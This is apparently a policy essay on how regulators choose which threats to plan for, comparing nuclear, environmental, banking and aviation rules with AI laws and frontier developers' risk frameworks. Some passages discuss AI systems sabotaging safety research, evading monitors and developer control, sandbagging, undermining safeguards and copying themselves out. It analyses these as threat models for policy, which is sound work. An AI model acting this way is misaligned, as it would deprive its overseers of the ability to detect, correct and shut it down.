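The NRC gradually adopted what it calls risk-informed regulation, in which probabilities guide decisions alongside design-basis accidents and multiple layers of protection. In 1986 it set a goal that reactor accidents should increase a nearby resident's risk of dying in an accident by no more than 0.1 percent. In 1988 it required plants to be able to cope with a complete loss of alternating current, typically for four or eight hours, which was outside the original design basis.

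### Fukushima and the assumed damage

On 11 March 2011, an earthquake off Japan sent a tsunami more than 14 metres high into the Fukushima Dai-ichi plant, whose defences could handle about six metres. The earthquake and the wave cut off most of the plant's electricity for far longer than eight hours, and three reactors melted down.

In 2002 a Japanese government panel warned that a great tsunami earthquake could occur anywhere along the offshore trench, and it put the chance at about 20 percent within 30 years. In 2008 the plant's owner, Tokyo Electric Power Company, used the panel's assumptions to calculate that a wave could reach 15.7 metres at the plant. Managers doubted the assumptions and asked outside engineers to study the matter further. The managers had a plausible path to flooding and a probability for the earthquake, but didn't accept either as a basis for action.

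Hindsight makes this warning look clearer than it was, and a seawall of that height would have been expensive. Moving some backup generators uphill would have cost much less, and the company could have justified it on weaker evidence.

American nuclear regulators require plants to prepare for severe damage without predicting its cause. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Mitigation of Beyond-Design-Basis Events* (2019) made its 2012 orders permanent. Operators must assume that a plant has been severely damaged and has lost its normal alternating current indefinitely, and they must have a way to keep the core and spent fuel cool and protect the containment building. Portable pumps and generators can do much of this whether a flood, an earthquake or something unforeseen has cut the power.

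Some commenters wanted the rule to name particular threats, such as solar storms, cyberattacks on the electric grid and explosions in nearby gas pipelines. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission replied that the possible events were unbounded, so plants should prepare for a damaged state that such events might produce. This approach avoids having to argue over which causes are plausible or estimate a probability for each. But someone still has to choose which damage to prepare for, and a plant that is ready to lose its power supply may not be ready for an event that also destroys the portable pumps.

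The commissioners approved the rule by three votes to two, according to Power Magazine's *NRC Greenlights Final Rule Governing Nuclear Plant Mitigation of Severe Events*. The dissenters objected that it didn't require plants to protect the new equipment against the larger floods and earthquakes that recent studies had found possible. The final rule also dropped a proposed requirement for drills, leaving them to guidance that recommends one every eight years.

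In 2026 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) moved back towards probabilities. President Trump had ordered it in May 2025 to focus safety assessments on "credible, realistic risks", using thresholds based on data where feasible. *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, which the NRC proposed in July 2026, would require plants to treat events according to their estimated frequency. According to NRC slides for a public meeting in August, plants would analyse design-basis events with traditional cautious methods and beyond-design-basis events under realistic conditions. Events in a further category would get no regulatory treatment unless another regulation required it. The NRC expected to publish the final rule in December 2026. The whole package could save the agency and the industry as much as $1.86 billion, according to Nuclear News' *A closer look at the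 NRC’s reactor licensing revamp* (2026).

Engineers can use long records to estimate how often a pump fails. They have much less evidence for estimating the chance of a flood bigger than any on record at a site, and the Japanese managers had doubted an estimate of this kind. The NRC's proposal would partly allow for this uncertainty by requiring analysts who use best estimates for rarer events to check for "cliff-edge effects", in which slightly worse conditions cause far more damage, as when a wave just clears a seawall.

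### Choosing attackers without estimating the chance of attack

American nuclear plants must also be able to stop armed attackers. Since 1979, the NRC's rules have included "design basis threats", which describe the attackers a plant's guards must be able to defeat. Operators must meet this standard however unlikely an attack is.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) revised its descriptions of potential attackers after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Its *Design Basis Threat* (2007) requires guards to prepare for attackers who are willing to die, who may come in several groups and who may have help from an employee. The attackers may also bring a bomb by land or water, and the final rule added cyberattacks. The NRC keeps secret the number of attackers guards must prepare for and their exact weapons.

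One commenter complained that the proposed rule did not cover every conceivable attack. The NRC replied that it didn't intend to cover the worst case, because there is "no theoretical limit" to the attacks people can conceive. It considers tactics that potential attackers have used, discussed or trained for. To set the size of the attacking force, its analysts studied hundreds of terrorist attacks over several years, including the few very large ones. They used past frequencies to describe a realistic attacker, but not to calculate the chance of an attack.

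The NRC also limits the threat to the largest force that private guards can "reasonably be expected" to defeat. It left out attacks from the air because stopping an aircraft takes military weapons. In about 820 comments, people asked for shields of steel beams and cables around the plants, or something similar. The NRC rejected the shields and relied on airport security and the armed forces to prevent air attacks. It also ordered plants to prepare for the loss of large areas to fire or explosion, which would help after an air attack or an accident.

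Public Citizen, an advocacy group, challenged the limit in court, arguing that the rule should not depend on what private guards can handle. A federal appeals court upheld the rule in 2009. Public Citizen had a point, because an attack doesn't become less likely or less harmful when guards can't stop it. The NRC answered that other parts of the government were responsible for the attacks it left out. An AI developer could give the same answer about a foreign intelligence service that tries to steal its model, but only if a government has agreed to help protect the model.

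The NRC has also been reconsidering these rules. In December 2025 it proposed an expiry date for a rule that makes designers of new reactors assess the impact of a large aircraft, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC proposes rule changes in response to EO*. In June 2026 it proposed rewriting its security rules around "credible risks" (Nuclear Regulatory Commission, *NRC Proposes Major Modernization of Nuclear Security Requirements*, 2026). The Union of Concerned Scientists objected in *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) that the plan would let owners weaken their defences to save money.

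### Worst cases in environmental review

The National Environmental Policy Act, signed in January 1970, requires American federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major projects before approving them, but it doesn't require them to choose the safest option. Lawsuits under the Act therefore mostly concern whether an agency must consider a harm, not how much it must spend to prevent it.

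In 1978 the White House Council on Environmental Quality began requiring agencies to describe the worst case, and indicate how probable it was, if they went ahead with a project without important information that they couldn't obtain at a reasonable cost. In *Sierra Club v. Sigler* (1983), an appeals court applied this rule to a planned oil port in Galveston Bay, Texas. The court required the Army Corps of Engineers to analyse the effects of a supertanker losing its entire cargo there, an accident the Corps considered too unlikely to study.

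The Council came to believe that requiring worst-case analysis encouraged "endless hypothesis and speculation", and it dropped the requirement in 1986. Agencies now had to summarise the credible scientific evidence on "reasonably foreseeable" harms. These included low-probability catastrophes, as long as credible scientific evidence supported the analysis and it was not "based on pure conjecture" and stayed within reason. Opponents of a project now needed evidence to make an agency study a catastrophe, but if they had it, the agency could not dismiss the catastrophe just because it was improbable.

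The Supreme Court accepted the change in *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989), a case about a proposed ski resort in Washington State. State officials feared that development could cut a herd of mule deer by more than half, while the Forest Service expected a much smaller effect. A lower court had ordered a worst-case analysis. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed, holding that the Act had never required such an analysis and that the Council had good reason to keep very speculative harms from distorting decisions.

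*San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace v. NRC* (2006) concerned whether an agency could ignore a threat because nobody could calculate its probability. The NRC had approved a storage facility for used fuel at the Diablo Canyon plant in California without studying the environmental effects of a terrorist attack. It argued that such an attack was too remote a consequence of its decision and that an analysis without a probability would be meaningless. It also argued that the law no longer required worst-case analysis and that a public review might reveal secrets.

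The appeals court rejected all four arguments. The NRC was already spending heavily to protect plants against terrorists, so it could not reasonably call an attack too speculative to consider. It also did not need a numerical probability to examine how people might attack the store, where it was vulnerable and how much radiation might escape. The court separated considering a threat from acting on it more clearly than most participants in the AI debate do. The NRC then studied an attack and concluded that it would have no significant environmental effect, and the same court upheld that conclusion in 2011.

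A different appeals court disagreed in a 2009 case about the Oyster Creek plant in New Jersey, deciding that the NRC didn't have to study terrorism when it renewed a reactor's licence. It thought the link between renewing a licence and a terrorist attack was too weak, because an attack would depend on the terrorists' decisions and on failures by the agencies meant to stop them. By this reasoning, a reviewer could also exclude the deliberate misuse of an AI model, however likely it was, because a criminal's choice comes between the model's release and the harm.

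Agencies have gained more freedom since then. In 2023 Congress limited reviews to "reasonably foreseeable" effects and said agencies generally need not do new research unless it is essential and its cost and duration are reasonable. In 2025 the Council withdrew its regulations, including the 1986 test for catastrophes. That May, the Supreme Court told judges in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* to defer substantially to agencies' choices about which effects to study. Agencies now rely on the Act and their own procedures, so two agencies could treat the same improbable catastrophe differently.

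### Precaution in European law

In 1998 the European Union banned four antibiotics that farmers fed to animals in small doses to make them grow faster. Officials feared that bacteria in the animals would become resistant and pass their resistance to bacteria that infect people, so that doctors could no longer rely on related medicines. The EU's own scientific committee had found no immediate risk from one of the drugs, virginiamycin, and its maker, Pfizer, sued.

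In *Pfizer Animal Health v. Council* (2002), the EU's Court of First Instance upheld the ban and held that authorities may act before anyone has fully established that a risk is real or how serious it is. But they may not act on a "purely hypothetical" risk, and they must first obtain as thorough a scientific assessment as the circumstances allow. The available evidence must support the existence of a risk, but it need not be conclusive or quantify the risk. The court also said authorities could not demand zero risk, since nobody can prove that a product will never do harm.

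This standard is close to the American one of 1986, which required an agency to write about a harm it considered credible. The European authorities, however, could take a product off the market. The judges required them to justify the ban separately, by deciding what level of risk society would accept and showing that the ban was proportionate. Sweden's experience helped their case, because farmers there had managed without antibiotic growth promoters since 1986.

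Officials could study resistant bacteria in animals and people and look for signs that resistance was spreading. Nobody can yet study every step by which an AI system might sabotage research, so the *Pfizer* standard would be harder to apply to sabotage than to a novice seeking a biological weapon. It could support precautions against the novice if experiments showed that a model helped with the difficult steps.

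### "Severe but plausible" losses at banks

Bank supervisors use stress tests to check that banks could survive "severe but plausible" scenarios. In a stress test, a bank estimates its losses in a recession or a market crash and checks whether it would have enough capital left.

Before the financial crisis of 2008, most banks chose mild scenarios for their stress tests. The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, reported in 2009 that the losses in banks' "severe" scenarios had typically come to no more than one quarter's earnings. After years of calm, senior managers had often dismissed more extreme scenarios as implausible. Here the plausibility standard excluded too much, although the usual complaint is that it lets everything in. The people judging the scenarios would also have had to pay for the extra capital that harsher ones required.

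Supervisors responded by writing the scenarios themselves. In 2009, American regulators tested the 19 largest bank holding companies against a deeper recession than most forecasters expected, and told ten of them to raise a total of about $75 billion. Even that scenario underestimated unemployment, assuming an average rate of 8.9 percent in 2009 when the actual figure was 9.3 percent.

The Federal Reserve now bases its most severe scenario partly on past recessions. In that scenario, unemployment usually rises by three to five percentage points and reaches at least 10 percent. Past recessions give "severe" a definite meaning, but a future one can be worse. In the scenario published in February 2020, unemployment peaked at 10 percent. Actual unemployment reached 14.8 percent that April, after the pandemic closed much of the economy. The large banks withstood the downturn, helped by enormous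 government support for households and businesses.

A severe scenario can also test for the wrong risk. In its 2022 stress test, the Federal Reserve assumed a deep recession with short-term interest rates near zero. Instead, rates rose fast, the bonds held by Silicon Valley Bank lost much of their value, and its depositors panicked in March 2023. The bank was not yet taking part in the tests, but even if it had been, that scenario would have done little to expose its weakness. A developer that tests its model only against the most alarming attack could similarly miss weaknesses that other attacks would exploit.

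British regulators added two methods that start from the failure. In a reverse stress test, a bank assumes its business has collapsed and works out what could have caused the collapse. Under separate rules on operational resilience, a bank must decide how much disruption to an important service, such as payments, its customers could tolerate, then show that it can stay within that limit in severe but plausible circumstances. Like the American rule on portable pumps, these methods focus less on predicting causes and more on what has to keep working.

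### One failure in a billion flight-hours

Guidance from American and European regulators explains how engineers arrived at aviation's target of one in a billion flight-hours for a catastrophic failure. Historically, large aircraft had about one serious accident per million flight-hours, and failures of aircraft systems caused about a tenth of these. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, so they allowed one such accident per 10 million hours. They then assumed, admittedly arbitrarily, that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided the allowance equally:

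(1 ÷ 1,000,000) × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 1 ÷ 1,000,000,000

Engineers could not confirm this target by flying one type of aircraft and counting failures. To be 95 percent confident that a failure happens less than once in a billion hours, they would need about three billion hours without one. The world's airliners together might take half a century to fly that many hours. Engineers instead test the parts and combine their failure rates. If two independent systems each fail once in 100,000 hours and either one can keep the aircraft flying, the chance of both failing in the same hour is one in 10 billion.

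That calculation assumes that failures are independent, as Rasmussen's did, so regulators don't rely on it alone. European rules have long prohibited designs in which any single failure, however improbable, could cause a catastrophe, and the American regulator added the same principle to its main rule on aircraft systems in 2024. Regulators also don't ask for the probability of an error in aircraft software, because they know of no reliable way to calculate it. Instead, they require developers to follow stricter procedures for designing, checking and testing software whose failure would do more harm.

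Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people and showed how a safety analysis can fail despite all this experience. In both, flight-control software reacted to a single faulty sensor and repeatedly pushed the nose down. Boeing had rated the danger as less than catastrophic because it assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and correct it within seconds. Boeing couldn't predict from long records on the sensors how pilots would respond to several alarms and a new system at once.

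### Which conditions hold for AI

AI developers have few of the advantages that make aviation's target usable:

| Danger | Long record | Stable technology | Adaptive opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure of aircraft equipment | Yes | Mostly | No |
| Reactor accident | For parts, not for meltdowns | Mostly | No |
| Armed attack on a reactor | A few similar attacks | Mostly | Yes |
| Bank failure | A few crises | No | Banks can adjust to the test |
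| AI-assisted fraud | Yes, but it dates quickly | No | Yes |
| Novice seeking a biological weapon | Almost none | No | Yes |
| Sabotage by an AI system | No catastrophic cases | No | Possibly the system itself |

AI has one advantage over aviation, which is that its record of use grows faster. A popular model might take part in three billion conversations within weeks. If none of them contained a certain failure, the developer could be 95 percent confident that it happened less than once in a billion conversations of that kind. But the developer would have to be able to recognise the failure, and ordinary conversations provide little evidence about a skilled attacker who hasn't tried yet. Each new model would also need a new record, whereas an aircraft type may fly for decades.

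Reactor engineers collected better data on pumps and valves, and AI developers can do the same for individual safeguards, for example by measuring how often a filter misses a dangerous request. But a second filter trained on the same data as the first may miss the same requests and so add almost no protection. Attackers will also look for requests that the filters miss, so even a failure rate that was accurate in past use may not last.

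For misuse, the design basis threat is a closer model than the aviation target. A developer could specify an attacker's skill, money, time and access to equipment, then test whether its safeguards would stop that attacker, without first estimating how many such people exist. The NRC, however, could study terrorist groups whose abilities changed slowly. An AI model can make a novice more capable, so a developer would have to revise its description of the attacker with each new model.

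The rule the NRC adopted after Fukushima suits sabotage better, because nobody has a record of motives or methods that could be used to describe the saboteur. A developer could assume that a model has already corrupted some of the developer's safety research and that the automated monitor missed it, then ask whether people could find the errors, restore trusted copies of the work and shut the model down. The NRC had an easier task, since engineers agree that a damaged reactor needs cooling and containment. AI developers would first have to agree on what must keep working after sabotage.

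## What AI laws and codes require developers to consider

Lawmakers have started to decide which threats AI developers must consider. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026, and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect a year later. In the European Union, the AI Act has placed duties on the makers of the most capable general-purpose models since August 2025, and a voluntary code describes a way to fulfil them. All three cover catastrophes that have never happened, and none requires a developer to have a numerical probability for a catastrophe before considering it.

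### "Foreseeable and material" risks in California

SB 53 is about "catastrophic risk". In the text reproduced by AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI laws, this means a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does at least one of these things:

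- It gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- Without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes risks from information that people can already find in much the same form from a source other than this kind of AI model. It also excludes lawful activity by the federal government, and harm from a model combined with other software if the model didn't materially contribute to the harm. A fall in share prices doesn't count as property damage.

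AI-assisted fraud, for which analysts have the best data, mostly falls outside this definition. A criminal usually directs the model, and a thousand separate frauds costing $2 million each would not count as one $2 billion incident. The definition covers a novice seeking a biological weapon if the model gives expert-level help and the attack could hurt enough people. Sabotage of safety research might count as evading the developer's control, but the deaths or damage would still have to come from a single incident. The Act also requires large developers to explain how they manage the risk of a model getting around oversight inside the company. Because the Act selects threats by severity, it covers the two with the weakest probability estimates and largely omits fraud, which has the strongest.

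The Act doesn't define "foreseeable" or "material", and it gives no figure for likelihood. "Foreseeable" need not mean likely. The 1986 American environmental rule, for example, treated improbable catastrophes as reasonably foreseeable if credible evidence supported them. "Material" is harder to apply without some view of likelihood, because a risk can be immaterial if the harm would be small or very unlikely, and the Act already sets a minimum size for the harm.

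American securities law offers one way to interpret the word "material". In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the Supreme Court held that whether an uncertain event is material to investors depends on both its probability and its magnitude. California's courts don't have to apply that test to AI, but if they did, a one-in-1,000 chance of a pandemic could be material, and a developer would need only a rough idea of the probability.

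For now, developers make most of these judgements themselves. The main duties in California's SB 53 fall on companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each must publish a framework describing how it decides whether a model's capabilities "could pose a catastrophic risk" and what it does if they could. According to *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the bill sets no particular standards for these disclosures and only requires developers to explain "whether and how" they assess and manage such risks.

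The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, including a developer's failure to follow its own framework. The Act also prohibits misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts those that were reasonable and made in good faith. A developer that honestly dismissed a threat as immaterial would therefore be hard to penalise, even if it was wrong.

### What New York removed

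Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the condition that legislators amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her objection that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, bringing the Act close to California's law.

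| | SB 53 | RAISE Act, first version | RAISE Act, amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths or serious injuries | More than 50 | 100 or more | More than 50 |
| Damage | More than $1 billion | At least $1 billion | More than $1 billion |
| Ban on releasing a model | None | If it creates an "unreasonable risk of critical harm" | None |
| Usual deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
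| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The first version, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), came closer to a probability standard. Harm inflicted by another person counted against the developer only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor in the harm, better design or security could reasonably have prevented or reduced it, and the other person's conduct was "reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence" of what the developer did. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* describes this as a narrower standard than California's.

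Suppose experts estimated a one in 1,000 chance that a novice would use a certain model to cause mass deaths. If a court took "probable" to mean more likely than not, the attack would not have counted as critical harm, though a court might have read the phrase more loosely. Under the stricter reading, the developer would have had no duty under the Act to test for the attack, and the ban on release would not have applied. This probability requirement applied only when a human came between the model and the harm, not when the model acted alone. The first version could therefore have been stricter about AI systems acting alone than about biological terrorism, although analysts can test more of the steps in a terrorist's plan.

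The amended text, introduced in the New York State Senate (2026), drops the "probable consequence" test and the ban. It uses California's definition of catastrophic risk, with the same exclusions. It also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services that can write rules and consider further reporting requirements, so New York could later ask developers for more detail about how they judge likelihood. Large developers may not operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement, regardless of how dangerous the model is.

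### How the European code builds the list

The EU's code is voluntary and has no legal force of its own, but ALLAI's *GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) calls it the default way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter applies to models with "systemic risk", roughly those whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The experts who led the drafting assumed that the chapter would cover only about 5 to 15 companies, according to their statement in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

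A company that signs the code first draws up its own list of risks, considering threats to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. It must draw on examples ranging from major accidents to the concentration of power and animal welfare. It then narrows the list by asking, among other things, whether a risk is specific to highly capable models and could spread widely. Speed and irreversibility are reasons to take a risk more seriously.

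The company must also include four risks whatever its own analysis finds. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, lists them as loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The company does not have to show that any of the four is likely before studying it.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) invokes the precautionary principle for risks that scientists can't yet assess fully. From this it concludes only that companies should consider current trends in AI development and adoption when they identify risks. It also says that, in cases of doubt, companies should interpret its lists of risks in light of the probability and severity of harm. A company could use that passage to keep a far-fetched risk off its own list, but the passage would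 be a poor argument for dropping one of the four risks the code specifies.

For each risk on the list, the company writes scenarios, in whatever number and detail are "appropriate", and models the "pathways" by which the harm might occur. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) explains that the results should inform how the company designs its tests. A pathway that nobody writes down may therefore go untested, although the code also calls for some open-ended testing to find unexpected behaviour.

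The code requires the company to estimate probability only after these steps. The company must then estimate both the probability and the severity of each harm, using methods that are at least state of the art, but it may express the result in words. One of the code's examples combines "probability: unlikely" with "impact: high". The code therefore comes close to the mixed position, though a supporter of credible probabilities would object that "unlikely" is too vague.

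To decide whether a risk is acceptable, the company divides it into tiers based mainly on what the model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be above the tier the model has reached. The company adds a safety margin for weaknesses in its tests and safeguards, and may proceed only if it judges the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must restrict or withhold the model as necessary, add safeguards and repeat the assessment. The company sets the tiers itself, but it must justify them and tell the EU's AI Office what could make its justification fail.

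The code also uses something like the design basis threat that American nuclear plants must meet. Companies must protect their models from theft by outsiders comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals with several months and a budget of up to €1 million. They must also guard against insiders, including AI models that try to copy themselves out of the company's systems. The code does not require companies to estimate how often such attempts will occur.

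### Harmful manipulation at OpenAI

The code's compulsory list can make a company consider a threat that its own policy leaves out. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its main policy on severe risks, excludes persuasion under its criteria for what to track. But OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate 2026 document written to meet the Californian and European requirements, includes "harmful manipulation", which covers influence operations and election interference. California's definition would not have required this, since swaying an election isn't among the kinds of conduct it lists.

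The new document commits OpenAI to very little on manipulation. It describes three tiers for each of the other three risks. At the second biological and chemical tier, for example, a model can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat. Harmful manipulation has a heading in the same part of the document but no tiers. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and says it estimates probability and severity only for the other three risks.

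OpenAI argues that monitoring after release may deal with manipulation better than testing beforehand. That is reasonable for an influence operation, whose effects depend on how many people it reaches and what they already believe. But the code requires measurable tiers and an estimate of probability and severity for each of the four compulsory risks. OpenAI's published text meets neither requirement for manipulation, though it is a public summary and the version sent to the AI Office may contain more.

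Nuclear weapons receive similar treatment. OpenAI assesses a category of threats that includes them, but it builds safeguards mainly against biological and chemical threats. It says that people who want a nuclear weapon face large physical barriers, such as obtaining fissile material, and that nobody can study the problem fully without access to classified information. It promises to keep developing threat models. A law or code can require a company to consider a threat and still have little effect on what the company spends on it.

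### Assessing a model and banning it

A regulator that wants to ban a model may need stronger evidence than one that only wants the developer to study it. Anthropic (2026) proposed different tests for different decisions in its *Advanced AI Framework*, recommendations to governments published that June. The framework would keep "foreseeable and material" as the definition of catastrophic risk. Developers would focus on biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and automated AI research, because Anthropic considers these harms severe, hard to reverse and "plausibly enabled" by AI in the near term.

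The government would usually need more to stop a model. Under one set of options, an agency could act if the developer's assessment or an independent evaluation found a "significant risk" of catastrophe even with safeguards in place. It could also act if the developer hadn't completed the required reports, or if the evaluator was unqualified or had too little access. Remedies would include fines and a ban on releasing further models until the developer corrected the problem. To prevent overreach, a legislature could require the agency to go to court and forbid it from relying on its own assessment of the risk. If a catastrophe were imminent, the agency might be able to impose temporary measures before the court decided.

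In October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), under the draft the government could block a model only by showing a court that there was an imminent catastrophic risk. In June, imminence had been a reason to let the agency act faster, but the October draft made it a condition for blocking a model at all. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress.

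Imminence concerns when a harm will happen, so it can exclude a threat that is both severe and probable. If a model has corrupted a company's safety research, the damage might appear only years later, when the company relies on that research to control a more powerful system. Waiting until a harm is imminent could also mean missing the last chance to act, a danger Henry Shue described for climate change.

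There are still good reasons to ask for more evidence before a ban than before an assessment. Suppose, with invented figures, that a catastrophe would cost $100 billion. A ban would prevent it but deprive people of $5 billion in benefits, so on expected loss the ban is worthwhile if the probability of catastrophe is above

$5 billion ÷ $100 billion = 5 percent

An assessment would cost $5 million and have a one-in-ten chance of revealing a cheap way to prevent the catastrophe. It is worthwhile if the probability is above

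$5 million ÷ (0.1 × $100 billion) = 0.05 percent

If a threat has a probability of about 1 percent, the developer should assess it, but the government should not yet ban the model. Requiring the same evidence for both decisions would produce either too few assessments or too many bans. It could also delay the evidence needed for a ban, as Casper and colleagues warned.

When estimates vary widely, the burden of proof can matter more than the wording of the standard. If experts put the probability of sabotage anywhere between one in a million and one in ten, neither side may be able to prove its case. Under the European code, the developer must justify why it considers the risk acceptable before it proceeds, although it chooses the criteria. Under the October draft, the government would have to prove that the danger was imminent, even though the developer would hold much of the evidence. A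 high standard for bans is easier to defend if the developer must disclose that evidence.

### Whether the state laws will last

Congress could override the state laws, and Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reported in March that the White House was urging it to. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft that would pre-empt state AI laws for three years, according to Kelley's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group complained the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

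Anthropic's June proposal opposed pre-empting state laws unless Congress adopted rules at least as strong as the strictest ones the proposal recommended. The October draft would have overridden some state laws, and Anthropic said that its wording on this was "not precise enough" and would change. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, published in December, Smith (2026) expected the patchwork of state laws to survive the midterm elections but thought the results could lead to a federal standard.

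SB 53 expressly does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. If Congress overrode the state laws without replacing the duties they impose, American developers would have more freedom to choose which threats to consider, but those offering their most capable models in Europe would still have to assess systemic risks under the AI Act.

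## How frontier developers choose which threats to cover

The laws leave most of the choice to developers, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind have each published some account of how they choose. All four plan for a model that helps somebody make a biological weapon, but they differ over cyberattacks, manipulation and sabotage. None of them waits for a credible probability before considering a threat, though they leave some threats out for other reasons.

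### OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI sorts dangerous capabilities under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which it revised in April 2025. In May 2026, it still called the framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026). That August, it applied the framework again to the hacking ability of a forthcoming model (OpenAI, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026).

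The company tests its models for what it calls Tracked Categories and prepares safeguards for them. A capability belongs in a Tracked Category if it creates a risk that meets five criteria:

- **Plausible:** someone can identify a causal pathway by which frontier AI enables a severe harm.
- **Measurable:** OpenAI can build or adopt tests of capabilities that closely track the potential for that harm.
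- **Severe:** a plausible threat model leads to the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or to hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage.
- **Net new:** nobody could cause the same harm, on that scale, with that little skill or at that cost, using tools that existed without frontier AI (in 2021, for example).
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people feel the harm at once, or nobody has a feasible way to put it right.

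The "measurable" criterion concerns only what a model can do. For biological weapons, OpenAI tests whether a model gives useful help at five stages, from forming the idea to releasing the agent. These tests don't measure how many people want such a weapon or how many of them the police would catch first. A threat can therefore meet this criterion even when nobody has a credible estimate of its probability.

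OpenAI considers likelihood later, when a model has reached a capability threshold and the company has to decide whether its safeguards are good enough. A group of senior staff then considers the model's abilities, the evidence that the safeguards work and the remaining risk, which they don't have to express as a number. OpenAI's procedure is close to the mixed position, except that there must also be a good test for a threat before it gets full treatment.

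The severity criterion excludes many harms. OpenAI's financial limit is hundreds of times the $1 billion in California's law. The company says it set the limit high so that the worst risks would get enough attention, and that its other safety work covers many lesser harms. AI-assisted fraud would be unlikely to qualify, because criminals were defrauding people long before 2021 and the extra losses from AI would have to be enormous.

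Without the fixed date in the "net new" criterion, a developer could argue that each new model adds nothing because last year's model gave nearly the same help. OpenAI may still lower its safeguards if another company releases a dangerous system without comparable ones. It must first confirm that this has happened, announce the change and judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also remain more protective than the other company.

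### What happened to OpenAI's list

OpenAI's earlier framework tracked persuasion, nuclear and radiological weapons, and a broad category called model autonomy. The 2025 revision moved or divided all three:

| Capability | Status since April 2025 | OpenAI's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Tracked | Meets the criteria |
| Cybersecurity | Tracked | Meets the criteria |
| AI self-improvement | Tracked | Could speed up AI progress in ways that are hard to follow |
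| Long-range autonomy | Research Category | Threat model not mature enough |
| Autonomous replication | Research Category | Threat model not mature enough |
| Nuclear and radiological | Research Category | Nobody can study it fully without classified information |
| Sandbagging and undermining safeguards | Research Category | Needs more study, or does harm only by weakening other defences |
| Persuasion | Outside the framework | Does not fit the criteria |

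OpenAI uses the term Research Category for a capability that could contribute to severe harm but doesn't yet meet its criteria. One example is sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test. OpenAI promises to develop threat models and tests for these capabilities and to publish summaries of its findings where it can.

The company doesn't specify which criterion persuasion fails, but it points to its definition of severe harm, which is measured in deaths, grave injuries and dollars. If a foreign government used a model to swing a national election, there might be no deaths, and economists might never agree on the cost. The harm could be highly probable and still not qualify as severe. It would also be gradual, and voters could in principle reverse it at the next election.

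OpenAI says that many of the problems with AI persuasion need solutions at the level of society. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists what OpenAI would rely on instead, including limits on political campaigning with its products and investigations of influence operations. These steps are reasonable, but the need for action by others is a weak reason not to measure how persuasive a model is before releasing it. Defending against biological weapons also requires action by others, such as companies that sell DNA, and OpenAI tracks that threat. Google DeepMind, by contrast, added harmful manipulation to its framework in 2025, and OpenAI has since covered the subject in a separate document because of the European code.

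OpenAI cited physical barriers and secrecy as its reasons for moving nuclear weapons down its list of threats. The barriers make an attack less likely, but secrecy only makes the danger harder for a private company to measure. A critic could accept the barriers as a reason and still object that secrecy would move a threat down the list no matter how probable it was.

OpenAI's treatment of its old model autonomy category shows how much the choice of threats depends on having a test. OpenAI kept self-improvement as a Tracked Category because new abilities might arrive faster than people can check them, although faster research doesn't directly kill anyone. A model that undermines its own safeguards also makes other disasters more likely, yet OpenAI put that threat in a Research Category. One difference is that a company can measure how fast its own research goes. OpenAI's highest threshold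 for self-improvement includes producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keeping up that pace for several months. Sabotage can't be measured this way, and a model that sabotages its safeguards would benefit from hiding it. A rule that favours measurable threats may therefore give less protection against threats that a model can hide.

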